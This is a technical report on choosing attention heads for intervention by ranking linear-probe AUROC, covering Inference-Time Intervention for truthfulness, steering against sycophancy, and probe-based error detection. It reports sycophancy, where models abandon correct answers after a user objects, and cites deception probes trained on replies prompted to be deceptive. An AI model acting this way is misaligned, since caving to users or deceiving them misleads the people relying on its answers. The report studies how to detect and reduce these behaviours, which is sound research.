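# Selecting attention heads for intervention by the AUROC of linear probes

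## What does an attention head write, and what is a linear probe?

Linear probes are one way to choose where to intervene inside a language model. A transformer language model contains hundreds or thousands of attention heads, small parallel units that carry information from one position in a text to another. To make a model more truthful, or less likely to give in to a mistaken user, researchers train a linear probe, which is a small classifier, on the output of each head. They rank the heads by their probes' accuracy or AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. They then alter the output of the top-ranked heads while the model generates text. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version of this procedure and tested it on truthfulness.

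### The residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. The model picks the next token, appends it to the text and runs again.

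Each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of transformers on this fact and calls the running vector at each token the residual stream. At any depth, the stream equals the original token vector plus everything the previous layers have added.

Each layer has an attention block, which consists of the heads, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that processes each token position separately. Both parts "read" the stream, meaning they multiply it by a matrix, and "write" to it, meaning they add a vector to it. Only the attention heads move information between positions, so if a model's answer depends on a doubt the user voiced twenty tokens earlier, at least one head carried that information forward.

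### What one head computes

At a given token, a head goes through four steps:

1. It multiplies the stream at the current token by one matrix to get a query. With two other matrices it computes a key and a value for the current token and every earlier one.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the key's length, and applies softmax. The results are attention weights that sum to one.
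3. It adds up the values, each multiplied by its attention weight. The sum is the **head output**, a short vector.
4. It multiplies the head output by a matrix, the **output projection**, which maps the short vector to the full width of the residual stream, and adds the result to the stream.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, describes the last step of multi-head attention as joining the outputs of all heads end to end and multiplying the resulting vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that cutting this matrix into blocks, one per head, turns the product into a sum. The two forms give the same result, but the sum shows more clearly that the heads in a layer work independently and that each adds its own term to the layer's output. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same identity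 to examine the contributions of single heads.

For layer $l$ with $H$ heads, this gives

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{l,h}\, o^{l,h} + m^{l}$$

where $x^{l}$ is the residual stream entering the layer, $o^{l,h}$ the output of head $h$, $W_O^{l,h}$ that head's block of the output projection, and $m^{l}$ the vector that the MLP adds. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) and *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) write the layer in the same additive form. Li and colleagues drop the MLP term to keep their notation short, which is harmless as notation but hides a dependence. In the standard layout, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out equation by equation, the MLP reads the stream after the heads have added to it. A change to one head's output therefore reaches $m^{l}$ too, and then every later layer.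 The formula also leaves out normalisation, a rescaling of the stream before each block reads it.

The head output $o^{l,h}$ and the head's contribution to the stream, $W_O^{l,h} o^{l,h}$, are vectors of different lengths, and the literature doesn't always distinguish them. *Weight Patching* (2026) does, while *Function Vectors* uses "output" for the contribution to the stream. In this report, "head output" always means $o^{l,h}$, the shorter vector, before the output projection. Li and colleagues train their probes on that vector and make their edits there.

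*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gives the dimensions of Meta's LLaMA models, which much of the early work on head selection used. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the others by multiplication and division.

| Model | Stream width | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Numbers per head output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 4,096 | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 128 |
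| LLaMA-13B | 5,120 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 128 |
| LLaMA-33B | 6,656 | 60 | 52 | 3,120 | 128 |
| LLaMA-65B | 8,192 | 80 | 64 | 5,120 | 128 |

Larger LLaMA models have more heads of the same size. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, the same as LLaMA-7B, while Gemma-7B has 28 layers of 16 heads, or 448 in total. In LLaMA-7B, a head's output has 128 dimensions and the residual stream has 4,096, so each head can only write to a 128-dimensional subspace of the stream.

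### Labelled behaviour and the linear probe

Researchers need labelled examples to look for a behaviour inside a model. Li and colleagues took theirs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions on which many people hold false beliefs. Each question comes with several true and several false answers, which gave them 5,918 question–answer pairs labelled true or false. They ran every pair through the model and recorded each head's output at the last token. This produced a separate dataset for each head, containing 5,918 short vectors and their labels. The answers came with the benchmark, so each label describes text that the model processed, not text that it generated.

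Sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user at the expense of the facts, needs a different kind of example. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, used short dialogues. In one, the user asks whether *T. rex* lived closer in time to *Stegosaurus* or to humans, and the model correctly answers humans. The user then doubts the answer and asks whether the model is sure. They labelled a reply sycophantic if it apologises and switches to *Stegosaurus*, and non-sycophantic if it politely holds to the first answer. Across TruthfulQA, Gemma-3-4B went from a correct to an incorrect answer on 21% of the questions and stayed correct on 31%, so the behaviour is common enough to study.

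A **linear probe** is a classifier that predicts such a label from an activation, meaning any vector that the model computes along the way. The usual choice is logistic regression. For a head output $o$, the probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot o + b)$$

where $w$ is a list of weights as long as $o$, $b$ is a single number, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities match the labels as well as they can. The language model itself stays frozen throughout. Suppose that a head output had two numbers instead of 128, and that training settled on weights of 2 and −1 with $b = 0$. The head output (0.5, 0.2) would then score 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the sigmoid turns 0.8 into a probability of 0.69 that the example is positive. Geometrically, the probe places a flat boundary in the space of head outputs,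 and $w$ points straight across it from the negative side to the positive one.

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what the intermediate layers of a network contribute. A probe does not have to be linear, and a larger classifier will often score higher, but a powerful classifier can learn the task by itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews experiments in which researchers shuffled the labels at random, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. Non-linear probes did well on both the real and the shuffled labels, while linear probes tended to do much better on the real ones. A high score from a linear probe is therefore better evidence about the activation than a high score from a non-linear probe. A label is **readable** at a head when a probe can recover it from the head's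 output on examples that were not in the probe's training data.

### Steering, and the appeal of heads

**Steering** means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Ferrando and colleagues describe a simple case from earlier work, in which subtracting a multiple of a "sentiment" direction from the residual stream makes the model produce text of the opposite sentiment. Applied to a head, steering replaces the head output $o$ with $o + \alpha v$. The vector $v$ usually comes from the same labelled examples as the probe, and the steering strength $\alpha$ scales it. Because the output projection $W_O$ is linear, steering adds exactly $\alpha W_O v$ to the head's usual contribution to the stream.

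Many researchers instead add a vector to the whole residual stream. Others edit heads because they are small and numerous, and each can be adjusted separately. Li and colleagues altered only the top-K heads so as to be "minimally invasive", and contrasted this with earlier methods that edited the stream after the MLP. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) replicated the set-up on Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, and edited 16 of the 1,024 heads, or 1.6%. Unedited heads in later layers still compute on a stream that has shifted, so a narrow edit can have wide effects. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how far the model's next-token probabilities drifted on ordinary web text.

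Some experimental evidence supports choosing heads over the residual stream or the MLPs. Genadi and colleagues trained probes on all three in two models, steered with each, and measured how often the model's answer was correct after the user challenged it.

| Steering | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 53.6% | 49.3% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 46.9% | 39.0% |
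| MLP, probe direction | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| MLP, random direction | 45.1% | 42.0% |

Steering attention heads worked best in both models. A system prompt telling the model to stay truthful reached 48.1% and 48.2%, so on Llama steering beat the prompt by about one percentage point.

### Readable and causal

The MLP rows in that table show that a probe can detect a behavior accurately even when steering along its direction doesn't help. In Gemma-3, the MLP probes detected sycophancy with up to 97.3% accuracy, but steering along the direction they found did slightly worse than no steering. In both models, it did worse than steering along a random direction.

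Belinkov explains how this can happen. Researchers train the language model first, then train the probe on the model's frozen activations. Training the probe doesn't test whether the model uses the information the probe finds. A probe establishes a correlation between an activation and a label, but the later layers may ignore that part of the activation. In the two-number example, adding half the weight vector, (1, −0.5), to the head output (0.5, 0.2) raises the probe's probability from 0.69 to 0.96. The probability must rise because the edit is in the direction of the probe's weights. Whether the model's answer also changes depends on what the output projection and the later layers do with those two numbers, and the probe contains no information about either.

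The **causal effect** of a head is the change in the model's output when someone changes that head's output and lets the rest of the computation continue, so measuring it requires an intervention. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about which components matter, then testing those hypotheses causally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that probing studies from 2016 to 2019 built up a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but it urges care in drawing conclusions from presence alone.

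Li and colleagues interpreted a similar gap more hopefully. On TruthfulQA, their probes on LLaMA-7B distinguished true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model itself produced true answers. They took this to mean that the model has knowledge it fails to express, and that an edit might bring it out. The gap could also mean that the information sits in places that have little influence on what the model writes.

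A high probe score shows that the behaviour can be read from a head's output, but the intervention needs a head whose output changes what the model generates. Ranking heads by probe score uses the first property as a stand-in for the second. The top-ranked heads may affect what the model generates, or they may only carry information that the model uses elsewhere or not at all.

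## How is a head scored by AUROC?

Probe ranking needs one number for each head, measuring how well a probe can separate positive from negative examples using that head's output alone. The best-known studies use accuracy as this number and several later ones use AUROC. Up to the last step, the procedure is the same:

1. Collect texts that show the behaviour and texts that don't, and label them 1 and 0.
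2. Run each text through the model, and choose one token at which to read the heads or several tokens to average over.
3. Store every head's output there.
4. Set some of the examples aside.
5. For each head, fit a logistic regression to the remaining examples, with a penalty on large weights.
6. Score the held-out examples with each head's probe and compute its AUROC.
7. Sort the heads by AUROC.

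### Choices along the way

A label can describe a text that the model reads or a text that it is about to write. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared head probes like those of Li and colleagues with their own detector, which predicts whether an answer will be truthful before the model writes it. On Llama-2-7B, the head probes separated true from false statements in the TrueFalse dataset with an AUROC of 0.946. When the task was to predict whether the model's own answer to a TruthfulQA question would contain an error, their AUROC was 0.649. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that a head which separates true statements from false ones may not predict what the model does.

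The choice of token determines how much of the text a head's output can reflect. Li and colleagues read the heads at the last token of each question–answer pair, when the whole answer was available. Guo and colleagues read them at the last token of the prompt, before any answer existed. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had a model solve maths problems and then judge its own solutions, and read the heads just before it gave its verdict. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) also uses the last prompt token, but considers only heads at four depths, from halfway to seven-eighths of the way through the model.

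Tokens that reveal the label have to be excluded. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained deception probes on pairs of texts in which the system prompt tells the assistant to be honest or deceptive. A probe that used the system prompt's tokens could succeed by detecting one word, so they used only the reply, which is 7 of the 56 tokens in their example. Their probes read the residual stream, but the same problem arises with heads.

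The stored activations form an array of examples by heads by numbers per head. For LLaMA-7B and the 5,918 question–answer pairs of Li and colleagues, the array contains about 776 million numbers. Each probe uses only its own head's 128 numbers per example, so fitting a thousand probes takes little compute.

Li and colleagues split their pairs randomly into training and validation sets at a 4:1 ratio. TruthfulQA has about seven answers per question, and some are nearly identical, so a random split can put one version of an answer in the training set and another in the validation set. Splitting by question avoids this. Bajwa and Poesio held out 20% of the facts underlying their deception pairs, which keeps both members of a pair in the same set.

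The penalty in step 5 stops the probe from fitting accidents of the training data. The fit minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid o_i) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $p(y_i \mid o_i)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of example $i$, and a larger $\lambda$ forces smaller weights. Software often asks for $C$ instead, which is large when the penalty is weak. Guo and colleagues used $C = 1$ and first standardised the head outputs, shifting and scaling each of the 128 numbers to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Without this step, a head with small outputs would need large weights to produce the same scores, and the penalty would hold it back more than other heads.

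Four of these studies rank heads as follows:

| Study | Token read | Ranking score | Examples used for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Last token of question and answer | Accuracy | Validation |
| *What Does Activation Steering Control?* | Last token of prompt | Accuracy | Validation |
| Guo and colleagues | Last token of prompt | AUROC | Training |
| Gulati and Wunder | Last token of judging prompt | Larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC | Training |

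### AUROC as a pairwise probability

Write $s^+$ for the score of a random positive example and $s^-$ for that of a random negative one. With ties counted as half,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s^+ = s^-)$$

AUROC is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the probe scores the positive example higher, counting ties as half. For example, if a probe gives three positive examples the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negative examples 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, then 0.9 is higher than all three negative scores, while 0.7 and 0.4 are each higher than two. The probe orders 7 of the 9 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.78. A probe that ignores its input gets 0.5, and one that separates the classes perfectly gets 1.

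AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of positives above a threshold against the share of negatives above it, as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under the curve equals the pairwise probability.

Accuracy depends on the choice of threshold. At 0.5, the probe in the example gets four of six examples right, because it misses the positive at 0.4 and the negative at 0.8. At 0.35, it gets five right. If another head's probe gave every example half the score, all six would fall below 0.5, and accuracy at that threshold would be three of six. The AUROC is 0.78 in all three cases because the order of the examples doesn't change.

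A logistic regression fits an intercept, so its threshold is rarely this far off on data like its training data. The problem becomes serious when the data change or when researchers compare different kinds of probe. Bajwa and Poesio chose AUROC because no single threshold suits both logistic regression scores, which are centred at zero, and raw projections onto a mean-difference direction, which are not.

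Unbalanced classes are another reason to prefer AUROC. In Gulati and Wunder's test, Gemma 3 12B got 6.1% of the answers wrong on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A probe that calls every answer correct would be 93.9% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5. TruthfulQA is closer to balanced, with an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, but a probe that always answers "false" would still be right about 56% of the time. The 50% baseline that Li and colleagues give for random guessing therefore makes the weakest heads look slightly better than they are.

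A threshold also discards the order of the examples on each side of it. When the models in *Auditing the Judge* assess their own solutions, they produce a probability of "yes" and then a yes-or-no verdict. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the probability ranks correct answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.582 for the verdict.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration. A probe is calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the examples it scores at 0.8 are positive. Squaring every score between 0 and 1 would ruin calibration but leave AUROC unchanged. Gulati and Wunder report no calibration measure for this reason, and describe their probe outputs as scores, not probabilities. Calibration matters little when the aim is to rank heads.

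AUROC also doesn't depend on the size of the activations, which matters more for an intervention. If a head's outputs were a tenth as large, a probe with weights ten times larger would give identical scores. A head that adds almost nothing to the residual stream can therefore rank first. Guo and colleagues describe a faster selection rule that does depend on size. It picks the head in each layer with the largest distance between its average outputs for the two classes. They caution that this distance is sensitive to scale. A head with large outputs can have a wide gap between its averages even if the classes overlap heavily.

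Finally, AUROC gives every part of the ranking equal weight. Gulati and Wunder make this precise for a reviewer who checks the lowest-scoring fraction $m$ of a model's answers. If $R_m$ is the share of all errors that the reviewer catches and $\pi_0$ the share of answers that are wrong, then

$$\int_0^1 R_m \, dm = \frac{\pi_0}{2} + (1 - \pi_0)\,\text{AUROC}$$

For a given error rate, AUROC measures the average share of errors caught across all review budgets, from reviewing no answers to reviewing all of them. On Qwen2.5-7B and GSM8K, a probe for errors had an AUROC of 0.858 and the model's own judgement had 0.873, a difference within sampling error. But when only 5% of answers were reviewed, the probe caught 40.2% of the errors and the model's judgement caught 30.8%. Similarly, two heads can have the same AUROC even if one separates the clear cases well and the other does moderately well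 on all cases.

### The Gaussian relation

An AUROC is easier to interpret as a distance. Suppose that the probe's scores follow a normal distribution in each class, with the same standard deviation, and that the class means lie $d$ standard deviations apart. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one is then also normal, with mean $d$ and variance 2, because the variances of two independent draws add up. The probability that this difference is positive is

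$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With balanced classes and a threshold halfway between the means, accuracy is $\Phi(d/2)$, which is always lower for a positive $d$.

| Distance $d$ | AUROC | Best accuracy, balanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
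| 3 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

This allows a rough comparison between studies that report different metrics. The best head that Li and colleagues found in LLaMA-7B, the 18th in layer 14, had a validation accuracy of 83.3%. If its scores were normally distributed and its classes balanced, that would correspond to a distance of 1.9 and an AUROC of about 0.91. The best Llama head in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* had an accuracy of 0.785, which would correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.87 under the same assumptions.

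AUROC flattens out near 1. Moving the class means from three to four standard deviations apart raises it by less than 0.02, so heads with nearly equal scores at the top of a ranking can differ considerably in how far apart their class means are.

Guo and colleagues checked the formula on real probe scores. For one layer of Llama-2-7B on HaluEval2, a benchmark of true and false statements, the class means were 1.108 standard deviations apart. The formula gives an AUROC of 0.783, and the measured value was 0.790. They also tested scores that combine probes from all layers, across 18 combinations of model and dataset. The error ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points and was largest on TrueFalse, where AUROC exceeds 0.95.

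### The Fisher direction in *Auditing the Judge*

Gulati and Wunder rank heads without fitting a logistic regression to each one. For every head they compute the average output for correct answers, $\mu_1$, the average for wrong answers, $\mu_0$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the head's numbers vary together within a class. The Fisher direction is

$$w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

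The direction $w$ is the mean-difference direction, corrected for noise by giving less weight to directions in which the outputs vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. The small constant $\lambda$, set to 0.01, keeps the matrix inversion stable. The method projects the head's outputs onto $w$, computes the AUROC of the projections on the training examples, and scores the head by the AUROC or 1 − AUROC, whichever is larger. A head with an AUROC of 0.2 therefore gets the same score as one with 0.8, since reversing $w$ would change its AUROC from 0.2 to 0.8.

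They also prove that the Gaussian relation holds for a head's whole output. If both classes are normal with the same covariance, the AUROC along the Fisher direction is $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt{2})$, where $\delta$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the class means, which is the gap between them scaled by their shared covariance. Ranking heads by AUROC is then the same as ranking them by $\delta$. They use this to explain what the ranking measures in an ideal case and don't claim that real activations meet these assumptions.

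A small neural network takes its input from the 32 highest-scoring heads and predicts whether an answer is correct. Its held-out AUROC ranged from 0.813 to 0.914 across three models and two sets of maths problems. The experiment reads from the heads without altering them.

Gulati and Wunder write that keeping 32 heads reduces the number of inputs but "does not assert that correctness information is sparse across heads". When they varied the number of heads between 8 and 128, a logistic regression kept improving as they added more.

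*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) measures this more directly, using small neural-network probes on all 960 heads of DeepSeek-7B-Chat. The probes were trained to predict the difference between an answer's actual correctness and its predicted probability of being correct. The top 48 heads held 15.8% of the total predictive signal, summed over heads, and it took 526 heads to reach 80%. This sum recounts information that several heads share, so it shows how widely the signal is spread but not how much each head adds. In Li and colleagues' results, a single probe on the outputs of all heads together reached 84.4%, barely above the 83.3% of the best head alone, which suggests that the heads share a lot of information.

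*IDEEA* (2026), a steering method that ranks heads by held-out accuracy, gives a different account, in which many heads are near chance, with "no meaningful representation of the concept", and a smaller group clearly encodes it. Both accounts can be right for different labels. But a linear probe at chance shows only that a linear classifier can't recover the label from that one head, not that the head contains nothing relevant.

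### How a ranking changes

Averaging scores over tokens can reverse the ranking of two heads. Suppose a reply has four tokens, each with independent noise of the same size. Head A separates the classes by two standard deviations at the last token and not at all at the other three. Head B separates them by 0.8 standard deviations at every token. A has an AUROC of 0.92 at the last token, and B has 0.71. Averaging the scores over all four tokens halves the noise, but it also cuts A's gap to a quarter of its size while leaving B's unchanged. A's AUROC falls to 0.76 and B's rises to 0.87.

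Bajwa and Poesio found this kind of dilution in their examples of high-stakes conversations, where 53% of the tokens were formatting shared by both classes. They removed this formatting before averaging. They conclude that the best way to combine tokens depends on the behaviour and the dataset. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) compares the average, maximum and minimum over tokens for a different quantity, the entropy of each head's attention weights, which measures how widely the head spreads its attention. For Llama-3.1-8B on a question-answering dataset, these gave AUROCs of 0.87, 0.86 and 0.85 respectively. Each score comes from a probe that uses all the heads at once, so the AUROCs of individual heads may differ more.

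The penalty can reorder heads too. Suppose a head outputs two numbers whose noise has a correlation of 0.9. The first number separates the classes by one standard deviation, and the second doesn't separate them at all. A lightly penalised probe can subtract the second number from the first to cancel most of the noise, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. A heavy penalty moves the weights towards the mean-difference direction, which ignores the second number, and the AUROC falls to 0.76. A head with uncorrelated noise and a gap of 1.5 standard deviations scores 0.86 under either penalty, so it ranks below the first head under a light penalty and above it under a heavy one. The constant $\lambda$ in the Fisher direction has the same effect. Gulati and Wunder standardise activations only later, for the final classifier, so the same $\lambda$ affects heads with small outputs more.

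Scoring heads on the same examples used to train their probes inflates every AUROC, because a probe that combines 128 numbers can find some separation in pure noise. For normally distributed noise, 500 examples per class and no penalty, a Fisher direction is expected to reach a training AUROC of about 0.71 on an uninformative head, compared with 0.5 on held-out examples. A rare class makes this worse. Only 5% of Qwen2.5-7B's 7,473 training answers on GSM8K were wrong, and by the same calculation an uninformative head would score about 0.67 there, even though the dataset is much larger. The inflation is much smaller for strong heads than for weak ones, which narrows the gaps between them and makes it easier for a weak head to rank above a better one by chance.

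Ranking heads on training data, as Guo and colleagues and Gulati and Wunder did, made sense because it left the held-out examples untouched for testing the finished detector. Choosing heads by their test scores and reporting those scores would overstate the result. A three-way split avoids both ranking on training data and reusing test scores, since one part is used to fit the probes, another to rank the heads and a third for the final test. Even then, each held-out score has a sampling error, which matters more when there are a thousand heads to choose from.

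The exact order of the heads may hardly matter for detection. Guo and colleagues replaced the top-ranked head in each layer with a random one and averaged the probe outputs over all layers, as before. AUROC fell by at most 0.7 percentage points across three models and three datasets. Even the lowest-ranked head in each layer did well, giving 78.7% on Llama-2-7B and HaluEval2, against 80.8% for the best. Averaging about 30 layers hides much of the difference between single heads, so this doesn't show that individual heads are interchangeable. The order matters more for an intervention, because it alters only the top-K heads. When many heads have similar scores, small choices in the scoring determine which heads are selected.

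## How does the ranking become an intervention?

After ranking the heads, researchers still have to choose how many to alter, in which direction to shift their outputs, and how far. Li and colleagues made these choices in Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a method for making a model's answers more truthful, and much of the later work changes only one part of their formula.

### The edit

Once they had ranked the heads by validation accuracy, Li and colleagues selected the top K and left the others alone. For each selected head, they calculated a vector $v^{l,h}$ of length one that points from false towards true, and the standard deviation $\sigma^{l,h}$ of the head's outputs along it. While the model writes an answer, each selected head's output becomes

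$$\tilde{o}^{l,h} = o^{l,h} + \alpha\,\sigma^{l,h}\,v^{l,h}$$

The steering strength $\alpha$ is the same for every head, but it is multiplied by $\sigma^{l,h}$, which differs between heads. With $\alpha = 15$, a head whose outputs vary by 0.1 along $v$ gets a shift of 1.5, and a head whose outputs vary by 2 gets a shift of 30. A head whose outputs vary little along $v$ therefore gets a small shift, even if its probe has a high AUROC.

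Nothing in the added term depends on the text. The model receives the same push at every new token and for every question, including questions that it would have answered correctly anyway. In each layer, the output projection turns the shifts into one constant vector,

$$b^{l} = \alpha \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top-}K} \sigma^{l,h}\, W_O^{l,h}\, v^{l,h}$$

which can be stored as the bias term of the output projection. A model edited this way runs as fast as the original, and Li and colleagues published a LLaMA-2 model with the edit built in.

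### Mean difference and probe weights

The vector $v$ can come from either of two calculations on the same labelled outputs. The **mean-difference direction** is the average output for true examples minus the average for false ones, scaled to length one:

$$v = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert}$$

Li and colleagues use "mass mean shift" for a shift along the direction from a head's mean output on false statements to its mean output on true ones. The **probe weight direction** is the probe's normalized weight vector, $v = w / \lVert w \rVert$. Moving a head output along $w$ raises the probe's probability of "true" more than moving it the same distance in any other direction.

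The two directions agree when a head's outputs vary equally in all directions within each class, but can differ widely otherwise. In the earlier example, a head outputs two numbers whose noise has a correlation of 0.9. The first number separates the classes by one standard deviation, and the second doesn't separate them. The mean-difference direction is (1, 0). A lightly penalised probe has weights along (0.74, −0.67), which is 42 degrees away, because it subtracts the second number to cancel noise in the first. This helps the probe classify examples, but shifting the head's output along the probe direction also lowers the second number, even though its average is the same in true and false examples.

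The choice of direction also affects the size of the shift. In this example, the head's outputs have a standard deviation of 1.12 along the mean-difference direction and 0.49 along the probe direction, so the same $\alpha$ shifts the output less than half as far along the probe direction. A fair comparison requires tuning $\alpha$ separately for each direction, as Li and colleagues did.

### How many heads, and how far

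Li and colleagues had no theory for choosing $K$ and $\alpha$, so they tried a range of values on 81 questions and settled on $K = 48$ and $\alpha = 15$. Those 48 heads are 4.7% of the heads in LLaMA-7B.

A shift of 15 standard deviations pushes the head far outside the range of values it normally takes. Even for the best head's probe, the true and false averages lie only about two standard deviations apart, by the Gaussian estimate given earlier. The edit therefore moves a typical "false" output well past the typical "true" one.

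The main measure was the true\*informative score, the product of truthfulness and informativeness scores from two fine-tuned GPT-3 models. The product matters because "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and the benchmark's standard prompt tells the model to give that reply unless it is certain. As $\alpha$ increased, the score rose and then fell, because the model became more truthful but less informative.

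On Alpaca, the intervention raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%. On Vicuna, another fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, the score rose from 51.5% to 74.0%, although the implied share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. The gains were smaller when the models ranked ready-made answers. Alpaca ranked a true answer first on 27.8% of the questions before the intervention and 31.9% after.

The intervention, fitted on 5% of the questions, raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt raised it more, to 49.5%, and combining the two brought it to 51.4%. The effect also extended to three other question-answering benchmarks. With directions and settings from TruthfulQA, the edited model gained 4.7 percentage points on Natural Questions, 1.5 on TriviaQA and 4.5 on MMLU.

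### Comparing directions and places

The table shows LLaMA-7B's results with different directions applied in different places, each at its best $\alpha$. KL divergence measures how much the intervention changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text.

| Place of the edit | Direction | $\alpha$ | True\*informative | Truthful | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 0 |
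| Top-K heads | Random | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 0.02 |
| Top-K heads | Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4% | 34.7% | 0.06 |
| Top-K heads | Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% | 0.06 |
| Top-K heads | Mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 0.27 |
| All heads | Mean difference | 5 | 35.4% | 37.1% | 0.08 |
| Single coordinates | Mean difference | 15 | 39.2% | 55.3% | 1.95 |

Contrast-consistent search is an earlier method that finds a direction from pairs of opposing answers without using their labels.

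The mean-difference direction scored 42.3%, against 34.8% for probe weights and 31.2% for a random direction. Its score varied between runs with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so the size of its lead is uncertain. Still, the probe weights, which best separate true from false answers, were not the best direction for changing what the model wrote. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that a direction can track truth closely without causing the model to write truthfully. The difference between what a probe can read and what changes the output therefore exists within a single head as well as between heads.

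The random direction barely changed the model, even at 20 standard deviations. Li and colleagues took this to explain why such large shifts are safe. In their view, disturbing one head hardly affects fluency or knowledge, but purposeful shifts in many heads can add up to a change in behaviour.

The last two rows test the choice of where to intervene. In one, they shifted every head. In the other, they trained a single probe on the outputs of all heads together and shifted the coordinates with the largest weights, as many as the top-K heads contain. This second edit made the model more truthful than any other edit did, but only about 71% of its answers were informative, and its predictions on ordinary text moved much further from the original model's.

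Choosing whole heads gave the best score, which supports editing a limited number of heads and shifting each as a unit. It doesn't show that probe accuracy found the right heads, because the comparison has no control using 48 random whole heads, which would be just as sparse. The random-direction row uses the top-ranked heads and changes only the vector, so it doesn't test how the heads were chosen. Wang and Veitch later tested random heads.

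The all-heads row also depends on the link between $K$ and $\alpha$. Suppose that, for a given $\alpha$, every head's shift has the same length in the residual stream and the shifts point in unrelated directions. The length of their sum then grows with $\alpha\sqrt{K}$, which is 139 for 48 heads at $\alpha = 20$ and 160 for 1,024 heads at $\alpha = 5$. On this rough estimate, the two edits disturb the stream about equally, and the best strength falls as more heads are included. Comparing different head counts at one fixed strength would confound the choice of heads with the size of the total shift.

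### Sycophancy heads

Genadi and colleagues applied the same formula to sycophancy in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, using the probe weights as the direction and a negative $\alpha$ to steer away from it. They ranked heads by validation accuracy and searched over $K$ and $\alpha$. They preferred probes because probe accuracy indicates where to intervene before any steering, whereas purely contrastive methods require running the intervention to find the best place.

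They defined the sycophancy rate as the share of initially correct answers that turn incorrect after the user objects. Steering reduced it from 40.7% to 34.4% on Gemma-3 and from 51.7% to 25.0% on Llama-3.2. The percentages match whole-number counts out of 164 test questions, so it is possible to work out what happened to the answers:

| | Gemma-3, unsteered | Gemma-3, steered | Llama-3.2, unsteered | Llama-3.2, steered |
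|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 86 | 90 | 85 | 84 |
| Correct answer abandoned | 35 | 31 | 44 | 21 |
| Wrong answer corrected | 19 | 29 | 20 | 18 |

On Llama, the steered model abandoned less than half as many correct answers as the unsteered model, which accounted for all of its improvement. On Gemma, it abandoned only four fewer, which could easily be chance, and more than half of the gain in final accuracy came from correcting answers that had been wrong at first. The edit improved Gemma's accuracy, but this is weak evidence that it made Gemma less sycophantic.

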